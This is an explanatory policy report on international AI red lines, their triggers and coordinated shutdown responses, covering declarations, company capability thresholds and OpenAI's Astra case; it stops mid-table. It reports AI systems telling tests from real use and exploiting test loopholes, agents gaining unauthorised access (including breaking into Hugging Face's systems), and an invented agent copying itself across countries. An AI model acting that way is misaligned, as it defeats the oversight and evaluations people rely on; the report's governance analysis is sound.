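# Pre-agreed red lines for AI and coordinated responses when they are crossed

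## What it means to agree a red line and a response in advance

A red line for AI is an absolute limit on what AI systems may do or what people may use them for. Governments, scientists and companies have proposed many such limits. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which civil society groups launched in September 2025, urges governments to agree on a set of them by the end of 2026. A prohibition alone does not specify what anyone should do when a system crosses it, so some proposals add a response. The parties agree in advance on a trigger, which is an observable condition that starts the response, and on the actions that several companies or governments will then take together.

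In March 2026 the London policy institute Chatham House published a proposal of this kind for AI companies. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) asks companies to join international networks and task-forces and to work with governments and each other on "synchronized responses according to pre-agreed 'red lines'". The tools it names are model shutdowns, patches and circuit breakers. A patch removes a weakness in an AI system or in software that AI could attack. A circuit breaker automatically interrupts a system when a preset condition occurs. The paper gives the example of a model whose output would solve the main technical problem holding back someone who plans a biochemical attack.

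The recommendation is one bullet point in a list about sharing information. It does not specify which lines the companies should adopt, who would declare a breach or how one company would learn that another had acted. The paper also acknowledges that protocols among companies are "highly unfavourable" in the present competitive and politicised climate. Banking offers a working precedent for the general idea, though. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, regulators began to score the world's most important banks, and a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and a capital surcharge.

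For AI, seven steps separate the written limit from a system that has stopped and can safely start again:

1. A prohibition: the parties write down what must never happen.
2. A measurable trigger: they translate the prohibition into something that an engineer or inspector can observe.
3. Detection and notification: somebody notices the condition and tells the others.
4. A decision: a person or body with the authority to do so confirms the breach and starts the response.
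5. A technical action: companies restrict or shut down models, install patches or let circuit breakers trip.
6. A check: each party confirms that the others have done their share.
7. A restart: the parties establish that the danger has passed and restore service.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, uses the term "if-then commitments" for agreements to take specified actions when predefined conditions are met. A developer can make such a commitment alone, in a published plan called a frontier safety policy. A synchronised response is harder because each party's action is worth less if the others do nothing.

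### Models, weights and incidents

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Its weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can refuse a request, block a customer or withdraw the model entirely. Most people who talk about "shutting down a model" have a hosted model in mind. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them. The developer can take down the download page but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

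Many people who propose triggers rely on capability evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network without help. Developers run these tests before and after release. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, so the tests could miss a dangerous ability.

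Other triggers depend on events. An incident here means an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, or escapes its intended limits. Definitions vary, which matters when a trigger is based on one. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) limits the word to events with consequences such as injury, disruption to critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or property loss. An AI system that escaped its developer's control but had not yet hurt anyone might fall outside that definition. Loss of control is a narrower and more serious category, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues similarly require that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Responders would often know only afterwards whether there was such a path, so the full definition is poorly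 suited to triggering a timely response.

### Red lines on uses and on behaviours

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), written by members of one of its expert councils, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, distinguishes red lines on how people use AI from red lines on how AI systems behave. A red line on uses forbids people to use AI for a particular purpose, as the European Union's AI Act does with certain kinds of video surveillance. A red line on behaviours forbids the system to act in a certain way, whatever its user wants. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision) must not spy through somebody's webcam, even if doing so would help with a legitimate request.

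Red lines on uses and red lines on behaviours call for different enforcement. Authorities typically enforce a line on uses after the fact, by punishing whoever crossed it. For a line on behaviours, regulators can also impose design requirements and make the developer show before release that the system will stay within the limit. The council members add automatic shutdown as a fail-safe for when monitoring detects a violation. Shutdown suits behaviours better than uses. If one police force misuses a surveillance tool, withdrawing the underlying model also takes it away from every other customer, whereas a system that breaks into computers on its own may do so again wherever it runs.

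The council members want a line to be clear, to forbid something obviously unacceptable and to apply everywhere. They admit that several of their examples do not fully meet these criteria. Whether a model has "advised" on a weapon of mass destruction depends on what the user intended and already knew. Their ban on physical attacks by AI systems may have an exception for authorised military use.

A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, describes how drafters could deal with vagueness by marking out behaviour that is definitely acceptable and behaviour that is definitely not, then working through cases until the grey area between them becomes negligible. This method suits self-replication, where a system copies itself without human approval, because it consists of identifiable actions. "Power-seeking" is not yet well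 suited to it, because an agent that acquires more computing power may simply be doing its job.

### An agent in three countries

An invented case shows how much work each step involves. Suppose a company sells access to a hosted AI agent that writes software. A cloud provider in a second country notices that a customer account keeps renting servers, with no sign that a person is operating it. In a third country, university administrators find the same program on their research computers. It appears to be the company's agent, running outside the company's systems. The three countries have not agreed on any red line or response in advance.

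Lawyers in all three capitals would first ask whether anyone had broken a rule. If the agent copied itself, it crossed a red line on AI behaviour that may not be in any of their laws. If a thief copied it, ordinary criminal law covers the theft, and the police may want to treat it as a burglary and investigate at their usual pace. Nobody knows yet which happened, so a sensible agreement would let the response start before anyone finds out. It could define the trigger as any copy of a frontier model running on hardware that its developer has not authorised, if no responsible operator comes forward within, say, six hours. Without that definition, officials have to argue about whether an agent that has so far only cost someone money counts as an incident.

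Meanwhile, the cloud provider sees strange traffic but cannot tell whose model is producing it. The developer could identify the model if asked, but comparing weights would mean exposing its most valuable secret to a stranger. The university may delete the program and tell no one. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that private companies hold most of the information about AI failures, and that governments cannot coordinate against threats they don't know about. The World Internet Conference's assessors reviewed the public record of 24 countries up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. They also found marked gaps in joint emergency response and cross-border exercises. The assessment covers only what countries have published, so some private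 channels may exist.

Somebody then has to decide what to do. The developer's executives can withdraw their product, but that would cut off every paying customer over what may turn out to be a false alarm. Ministers may lack the legal power to order anything, which is why Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare emergency powers that predefined triggers activate. Each of the three governments has a reason to wait for the other two, because the first to act will be blamed if the alarm proves false.

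What the engineers can do depends on whether the model's weights have leaked, which may not be clear from early reports. If only the agent's outer program has spread, each copy still sends its requests to the model on the developer's servers, and blocking a few accounts would disable every copy within minutes. If the weights have leaked, switching off the developer's entire service would not affect the escaped copies, and only the cloud provider and the university could stop them. If the copies can communicate, shutting some down in one country on Monday may warn those due to be shut down in another on Wednesday. Rival companies' systems may also have the flaw that let the agent out, so those companies need the patch before the details become public.

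The nearest real event is only a rough match and involved one government and one company. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), Anthropic said that the order gave no specific details of the security concern, and it disabled both models for all users. The company could take the technical step immediately, but it and the government had no shared account of what had gone wrong.

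In the invented case, the next difficulty is trust. The cloud provider and the university both report that they have wiped their servers, but either might have kept a copy for forensic study or because a frontier model is worth a great deal of money. A government might also have reasons to keep one. Without agreed inspection rights, or at least an agreed form of proof, the developer has to rely on their word.

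An agreement could also set conditions in advance for restarting, such as a working patch, a successful repeat of the test that the agent defeated, and a fixed period without new sightings. Without such conditions, the parties have to bargain over when to restart. The developer wants its customers back and will say that the flaw is gone. If its competitors paused too, they lose business for every day they stay offline after the first one returns. Anthropic had restored global access to its Fable 5 model by 1 July, under what Bove describes as a fragile truce with the administration (*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

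### The case for drafting early

Wilkinson and colleagues do not expect governments to bind themselves soon. They argue that a serious AI crisis could weaken resistance to doing so for a while, and that officials would then have little time and should not have to negotiate from nothing. "Complete improvisation", they write, "is likely to be too protracted for an AI crisis". They draw on three earlier emergencies. In the 2008 financial crisis, central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed and could act. In the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, which infected more than 200,000 computers within a day, some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them early enough. In the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization had no means of enforcement, and countries responded separately.

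Three cases are too few to isolate the effect of preparation. The paper credits the 2008 response partly to other factors, including that the crisis hurt all the major economies at once. An escaped AI agent in three countries would probably not hurt them all.

Their remedy is an "off-the-shelf" agreement, a draft with a fixed core and interchangeable modules. Existing bodies could enforce it. States would draft it in calm conditions and leave the hardest questions, including enforcement and limits on sovereignty, until it was time to approve it. This makes drafting easier, but it also postpones the decision and the check on others, the parts of the invented case that most needed agreement.

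The paper's main example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a family of refrigerants, to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In the paper's account, a fully drafted, US-led text was ready years before the politics aligned, and countries could then adopt it relatively quickly. But Micronesia and Mauritius, along with Morocco, made the first proposal in 2009, according to the environmental policy institute IGSD (2016), and the United States, Canada and Mexico followed with their own. States wanted to reduce HFCs because they are powerful greenhouse gases, although they do not deplete ozone.

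Turning the draft into the Kigali Amendment took six years of discussions and one of formal negotiation, according to *Montreal Protocol at 30* (Birmpili, 2018), written from the treaty's secretariat. Delegates worked through the technical disputes first, partly in informal workshops where nobody had to defend a national position, and only then negotiated the wording. They could also rely on a treaty with 197 parties, a fund to help poorer countries comply, trade restrictions against outsiders and a system for monitoring compliance. *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft review by the UN Environment Programme, records that 173 parties have since ratified the amendment and that almost all have met their first targets.

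The Kigali Amendment is good evidence that early drafts and patient technical talks can prepare states for an agreement they are not yet ready to sign. It is weaker evidence that states can act quickly, since no emergency forced the decision and the cuts run from 2019 to 2047. If an AI agent were spreading across borders, states would have only hours or days to respond. AI also has no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol that states could amend.

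## What the international calls for red lines ask for

States that want to draft a treaty on AI red lines early could start from the growing number of public statements that scientists, companies, campaigners and heads of government have written since 2018. None of these statements is legally binding. They mostly cover what AI systems must never do, with less on who would notice a breach and what anyone would then have to do about it.

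### The texts before the Global Call

The earliest call is The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a list of twelve rights, obligations and prohibitions from a coalition of civil society groups. Under the last item, an institution that has set up an AI system must terminate it "if human control of the system is no longer possible". This item includes a trigger, a response and a responsible party, while some of the later, longer texts lack at least one of these.

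The drafters were thinking mainly of software that helps to decide on jobs, credit and criminal sentences, which its operator can simply switch off. The obligation to terminate a system works less well once the system has escaped, because an institution that has lost control of it may also be unable to shut it down. The campaigners behind the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* later applied the duty at the development stage, proposing that nobody may develop a system that people could not immediately terminate after losing control of it. A regulator can check this before release by testing whether the shutdown works.

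Chinese and Western scientists drew up the first list of red lines for advanced AI in this series in March 2024. They met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five lines:

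1. Replication and improvement: an AI system must not be able to copy itself, improve itself or create a system of similar ability unless people explicitly approve and help.
2. Power-seeking: it must not act to increase its power and influence "unduly".
3. Weapons: it must not substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
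4. Cyberattacks: it must not be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. Deception: it must not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system can do. A model that could copy itself would be over the line even if it never had. This makes the rule strict, but it also lets a developer test for a breach before release. The other lines depend on the deception line, because tests for dangerous abilities are of little use if the model can hide them. Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" are too vague to serve as triggers.

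The scientists also proposed a way to enforce the lines. Governments would register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Developers would have to demonstrate that their systems will not cross a line, and countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found their regulations good enough. Registration was meant to give governments "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models", but the statement does not specify who would use them, or when. The scientists presented the lines to senior Chinese officials the next day. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), though enthusiasm at a private meeting is weak evidence of policy. A later statement from the same series, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on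 AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, comes closer to planning for a breach by calling on experts and safety authorities to establish incident reporting and contingency plans.

Companies made their own promises at the AI summit in Seoul two months after the Beijing meeting. Sixteen companies originally signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai. The number later rose to 20, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework that sets out when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable". According to the UK government's summary of the pledge, in the most extreme circumstances a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could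 not keep the risk below its threshold.

The pledge sets a trigger and a response, but each company chooses its own threshold and judges whether its model has reached it. Outsiders, including home governments, contribute only "as appropriate". The pledge also covers only a company's own models, and nobody in Seoul promised to act if a competitor's model crossed a line.

Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed at the same summit to develop shared thresholds. They named two abilities that could pose severe risks: helping non-state groups obtain or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists the United States, India, Japan and France among the signatories. China took part in the discussions but did not sign. The ministers wanted proposals ready for discussion before the next summit,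 in France in early 2025. Governments and companies were still making plans for a common framework in Paris in November 2026.

### The Global Call

Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call on 22 September 2025 at a high-level meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary. The venue gave the call diplomatic visibility but no official status. Three non-governmental bodies organised the call: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.

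The statement is only a few paragraphs long. Its signatories warn of engineered pandemics, mass disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and violations of human rights, and say experts expect meaningful human control to become harder in the coming years. They want governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. It should build on existing frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, and hold every provider of advanced AI to shared thresholds. The lines should also be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Fifteen months is little time for diplomats to agree on all this, since the Kigali Amendment took far longer even though it built on an existing treaty.

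The campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reported that more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations had signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at its launch, including nine former heads of state or ministers and ten Nobel laureates. By mid-2026 the call had more than 300 individual and 90 organisational signatories, with eleven former heads of state and ministers among them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, and Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind signed as individuals. Their employers are not among the organisations that signed, though the Chinese developer Z.ai is.

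The organisers chose not to endorse any specific line, leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats. They offer examples instead. Those on uses of AI would forbid:

- giving AI systems authority over nuclear launches or other critical nuclear command decisions;
- using weapons that kill people without meaningful human control;
- mass surveillance and social scoring;
- passing off an AI system as a human being;
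- generating child sexual abuse material, or manipulating minors through hidden interactions;
- deploying systems that persuade better than human experts in order to manipulate large populations.

The example red lines on behaviours cover weapons of mass destruction, self-replication and self-improvement without human authorisation, and systems that people cannot shut down. Another prohibits the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as agents that find and exploit unknown software flaws systematically faster than defenders can patch them. This example comes closest to a measurable trigger, because the speeds of exploitation and patching can both in principle be measured.

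Governments have already backed some of the examples. The campaigners point out that the American and Chinese heads of state agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, and that all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance.

The Call probably could not have attracted such a broad coalition if it had specified the red lines. Former presidents, employees of AI companies and the campaign group PauseAI could all sign a demand for red lines without agreeing on where to draw them. But governments then had no text to accept or reject, so a minister could welcome the Call without committing to anything.

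The organisers want an eventual treaty to have three pillars: a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification, and an independent body, set up by the member states, to oversee implementation. National regulators would license advanced systems, require safety audits and punish violations. A technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could check compliance across borders. The pillars would help prevent a breach and punish those responsible, but they do not include a plan for the hours after a breach, when several companies or countries might have to act together.

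### What experts agreed on in the workshops

The campaigners held six workshops in five countries in the months after the launch. They report that the same six areas of risk came up "independently" every time: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety.

The best-documented workshop took place in London on 4 December 2025, at the seventh Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law. The 76 experts who took part came from 16 countries and included people from frontier AI companies and government AI safety institutes. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2025) sorts their answers into seven areas. These include all six from the campaign's list, with manipulation and children's safety merged into one. The paper adds autonomous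 control of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and financial markets. It also adds human rights and justice, which covers AI systems that decide criminal sentences or track people for their political beliefs.

The overlap is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks. The Athens workshop is one of the campaign's six, so its list is not independent evidence, and The Future Society helped run both the roundtable and the campaign. People who accept an invitation to discuss red lines are also likely to favour having some. The overlap does suggest that drafters could agree fairly quickly on the broad categories.

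They would have to argue over the content, since the lines in the report gathered "notable support" but, by its own account, not full consensus. On loss of control, participants discussed banning systems that update their own weights in real time. They also considered denying advanced models access to the hardware they run on and to large financial or cloud services, so that a model could not pay for its own expansion. For critical infrastructure, one proposed rule would let an AI system recommend an action but never execute it without a person. Governments that want the economic benefits of automation may resist this rule.

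One recommendation, which the participants called a capability-based stop-gap, comes close to a pre-agreed response. When a model reached a specified milestone, stricter restrictions would apply automatically, and developers might have to slow down or stop. The participants left the milestones undefined and noted that any cut-off will look arbitrary to somebody, because AI systems already help to build and improve other AI systems and the improvement is continuous. They also expected governments and companies to claim exemptions on national security grounds.

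The participants were more cautious about treaties than the Global Call was. They broadly agreed that the practical approach was to build limits into public procurement, financing and sector regulations, and to harmonise these through existing coalitions. For CBRN weapons, several preferred to have courts apply the existing treaties to AI rather than negotiate a new one that might turn out weaker. Another proposal was for governments to license independent organisations to audit frontier models, and a developer whose model failed might lose its operating licence. A regulator could withdraw that operating licence in an emergency, whereas most of the international statements propose nothing that a regulator could withdraw.

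### From Delhi to Geneva to New York

The campaigners had proposed steps for meeting their deadline. States could endorse initial red lines at the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026. The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance could then consult widely and publish a list of clear, verifiable lines in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, either the UN General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing states would start them.

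The campaigners held one of their workshops alongside the Delhi summit. In their own account of progress since the launch, they mention no red line that governments endorsed there.

The Geneva dialogue, on 6 and 7 July, was the first dedicated meeting on AI governance for all UN members. The EU's statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), delivered by the Commission official Roberto Viola, suggests how modest expectations were. Viola named no red lines, although the EU has some in its own law. He said that recent developments in frontier AI had shown the importance of timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness, and he proposed measuring success by how clear the discussion was and how willing participants were to keep working together. The dialogue does not seem to have started talks on shared thresholds, because in late September two of the Global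 Call's organisers were still urging governments to open them.

The General Assembly's session in September 2026 prompted two further statements, one from national leaders and one from civil society. Neither is an Assembly resolution. On 24 November, five weeks before the Global Call's deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to create a global AI safety framework within a year, according to Euronews' *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial* (2026). If states take the full year, the framework will arrive almost a year after that deadline.

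### The Call for Control

The leaders' statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), came out on 21 September on the website of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, who had initiated it with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. Its signatories observe that capable AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They ask three groups to act:

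1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

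The leaders' third demand is the closest that a group of governments has come to endorsing a pre-agreed trigger. It would require states to meet once a model reached a capability threshold set in advance. The leaders do not use the phrase "red line" or name any prohibited use or behaviour.

A meeting is a limited response, but if it were triggered automatically, no single government would have to call for one. That could solve one problem from the invented case of the escaped agent, in which three governments each waited for the others to act first. How much it helped would depend on details that the leaders leave open, such as how quickly states must meet and whether they could decide anything there. The institution would also need to learn that a model had reached the threshold. The developer will usually know first, often before release, but the leaders do not propose requiring it to tell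 the institution. They ask UN members only to "explore" creating such a body.

The Call opened with 22 signatories: the president of the European Commission and leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not on the list Stanciuc saw. By 24 September more than 27 heads of state and government had signed, according to the civil society groups that met in New York that week.

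The Global Call's organisers argue that an agreement can succeed despite such gaps. They cite the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which middle powers and civil society achieved although the largest military powers refused to join. The comparison is limited. A country that bans landmines can destroy its own stock, whereas most frontier models belong to American and Chinese companies, which the Call's signatories cannot directly control. These countries do control access to their markets, which the scientists in Beijing wanted to use as leverage, but the leaders did not mention this option.

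### A limit on self-improving AI

Three days after the leaders' statement, CeSIA, The Future Society and the campaign group AI Safety Connect published a more demanding one. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve themselves, until it can be done safely. CeSIA and The Future Society chose this specific red line a year after helping to organise the Global Call, which deliberately endorsed no particular line.

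The groups argue that institutions need time to deal with every other risk from AI, and that systems that improve themselves would widen the gap between the technology and the people trying to govern it. Frontier companies already warn about the threshold of self-improvement and have written limits, but they "set, measure, and judge their own limits". The groups want governments to turn these limits into one common threshold that outsiders verify.

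This is more practical than starting from nothing, but the objection from the Athens Roundtable still applies. If AI systems already help to build their successors, a limit on self-improvement has to specify how much help is too much, or how little human involvement is too little. The Beijing scientists' test was whether humans approve and assist the improvement. That is easier to check than the pace of improvement, but a company could satisfy it with an employee who approves everything.

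The groups go further than the leaders on enforcement and emergencies. They want an independent authority to be able to make developers demonstrate that their most capable systems, including those used only internally, meet safety requirements. They want auditors, rather than companies, to set the scope of tests and incident investigations. They also want governments to build the capacity for an international crisis response, "including appropriate shutdown mechanisms". The statement does not specify who could order a shutdown or which countries would have to take part. By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed it, far fewer than had backed the Global Call's less specific demand.

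### The Paris declaration

Companies and governments signed a joint declaration on 9 November 2026, at a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies on the first day. The next day's version, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine states. It no longer lists the Japanese company Sakana AI, which leaves nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions.

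Developers commit in the declaration to "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". The commitment extends to training and internal use, so it covers unreleased models. The words "within their control" exclude copies of open-weight models that others have downloaded, which matters because several signatories release or host such models. Policy makers, researchers and developers also commit to early warning systems intended for "collective responses to emerging threats". They promise only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help companies and governments coordinate.

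Developers have promised to build shutdown mechanisms but have not agreed when to use them. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the signatories set no shared risk limits and that CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. Still, responding to a crossed red line requires working shutdown mechanisms, and companies can build and test those before governments decide what should trigger them.

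### Lines, triggers, responses and enforcers

The table shows how far each text goes in naming a line, a trigger, a response and an enforcer (someone with the power to make the parties comply).

| Text | Line | Trigger | Response | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Public Voice, 2018 | Secret profiling; general-purpose scoring of citizens | Human control is no longer possible | The institution terminates its system | None named |
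| IDAIS, Beijing, 2024 | Five lines | None precise enough to use | Loss of market access; unspecified "levers" against dangerous models | National regulators and an international audit |
| UK government, Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Each company sets its own | Risk stays above the company's threshold | The company does not develop or deploy the model | None beyond the company |
| UK government, Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Two areas of severe risk, but no ban | Shared thresholds, to be developed | None | None |
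| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, 2025 | Examples only | None | Penalties, but no emergency plan | National regulators and an independent treaty body |
| The Future Society, Athens Roundtable, 2025 | Several, without full consensus | Capability milestones, undefined | Automatic restrictions, slowdown or halt | Regulators and licensed auditors |
| President of the Republic of Finland, Call for Control, 2026 | None | Capability thresholds, undefined | States meet | Possible international institution, with no stated power to compel |
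| AI Safety Connect, 2026 | Limit on recursive self-improvement | Common threshold, to be set | International crisis response, including shutdown | Independent authority |
| Government of the Netherlands, Paris declaration, 2026 | None | None | Shutdown mechanisms and alerts | National authorities, for safety standards |

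## Capability thresholds as triggers

The Call for Control asks states to meet when a model crosses a capability threshold, and participants at the Athens Roundtable wanted restrictions to start at one. Neither defined the threshold. Several AI companies have defined their own, partly to honour the pledge they made in Seoul and partly because they have to decide whether a model is safe before it can harm anyone. Their thresholds are the most detailed triggers available, but two companies can still judge the same model differently.

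### From a prohibition to a test

A rule that AI must not attack power grids is a poor trigger, because the only certain sign of a breach is an attack. A developer who wants earlier warning has to test the AI on tasks that would reveal whether it could carry one out.

The World Economic Forum council members set three criteria for a red line: clarity, obvious unacceptability and universality. Clarity matters most for a test because it requires the forbidden behaviour to be measurable. Their line on weapons advice falls short, and so do their bans on defamation and discrimination. Defamation has grey areas, and its legal definition differs between countries, as do the groups that discrimination law protects. The council members also want compliance to take real engineering work, well beyond filtering the model's output. Regulators could, for example, require a safety case, which is a structured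 argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out one route from a feared harm to a test:

1. Define the harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
2. Describe a plausible path by which an AI model could cause it.
3. State what the model would have to be able to do. This is the capability threshold.
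4. Choose automated tests of related skills, and fix in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached the threshold.
5. Weigh the scores with other evidence, such as experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model.

The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests and give it the best available tools, as a determined attacker would. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because people may later find ways to improve the same model's performance. A test score is only indirect evidence of danger, since a model could do well on every task and be little use to a real attacker, or do badly and be dangerous in a way nobody thought to test.

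### Three companies' thresholds for cyberattacks

OpenAI has two thresholds for cyberattacks. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches "Critical" if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

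At the High threshold, OpenAI requires stronger security, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. At the Critical threshold, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Top management decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. It is less clear who now does the underlying work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

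The table of thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has no entry for cyberattacks. It covers known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, AI systems that could sabotage high-stakes work, and automated research. A model that was very good at hacking would matter under this policy mainly if it could use that skill for something on the list, such as tampering with the training of later models. Anthropic deals with some legal requirements in separate documents, which may treat cyberattacks differently. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

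Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes them as internal alerts that raise safety requirements, much like the other two companies' triggers. He criticises all three companies for handling each hazard separately. None has an explicit response for a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of a biology laboratory, or for a model that escapes but cannot improve itself.

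### How OpenAI used its Critical threshold

OpenAI had some warning that its models were approaching these lines. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), one model scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and a newer one scored 76% in November. The company began planning as though each new model could reach the High level.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in an unreleased model called Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. The company was also cautious because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. Astra was not involved, but after the break-in OpenAI stopped some training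 for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in browser software. During this test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws (zero-days). In trials led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and it gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

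OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). By then the company had trained the model to refuse more harmful requests, added monitoring and limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

This is good evidence that a capability threshold can start a costly response before release. OpenAI also responded more than three weeks sooner than if it had waited for a firm finding, because it acted when it could not rule out the danger. It is weaker evidence of a binding limit, because OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged its own safeguards sufficient. Its 2025 framework did not specify what safeguards a Critical model would need, and the company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI announced the revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*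 (2026) on 18 August, eleven days after the alarm. Outsiders had no standard set in advance for checking the decision to release.

### Where the companies' lines diverge

Under Anthropic's policy, Astra's hacking ability alone would not have crossed any threshold in the table. Both companies have thresholds for other dangers, but they define them differently or attach different actions to them.

| Danger | OpenAI, Critical threshold | Anthropic, threshold and company plan | How one model could get two verdicts |
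|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Attacks many well-protected systems without human help; halt development until safeguards are specified | No threshold in the table | Astra crosses only OpenAI's line |
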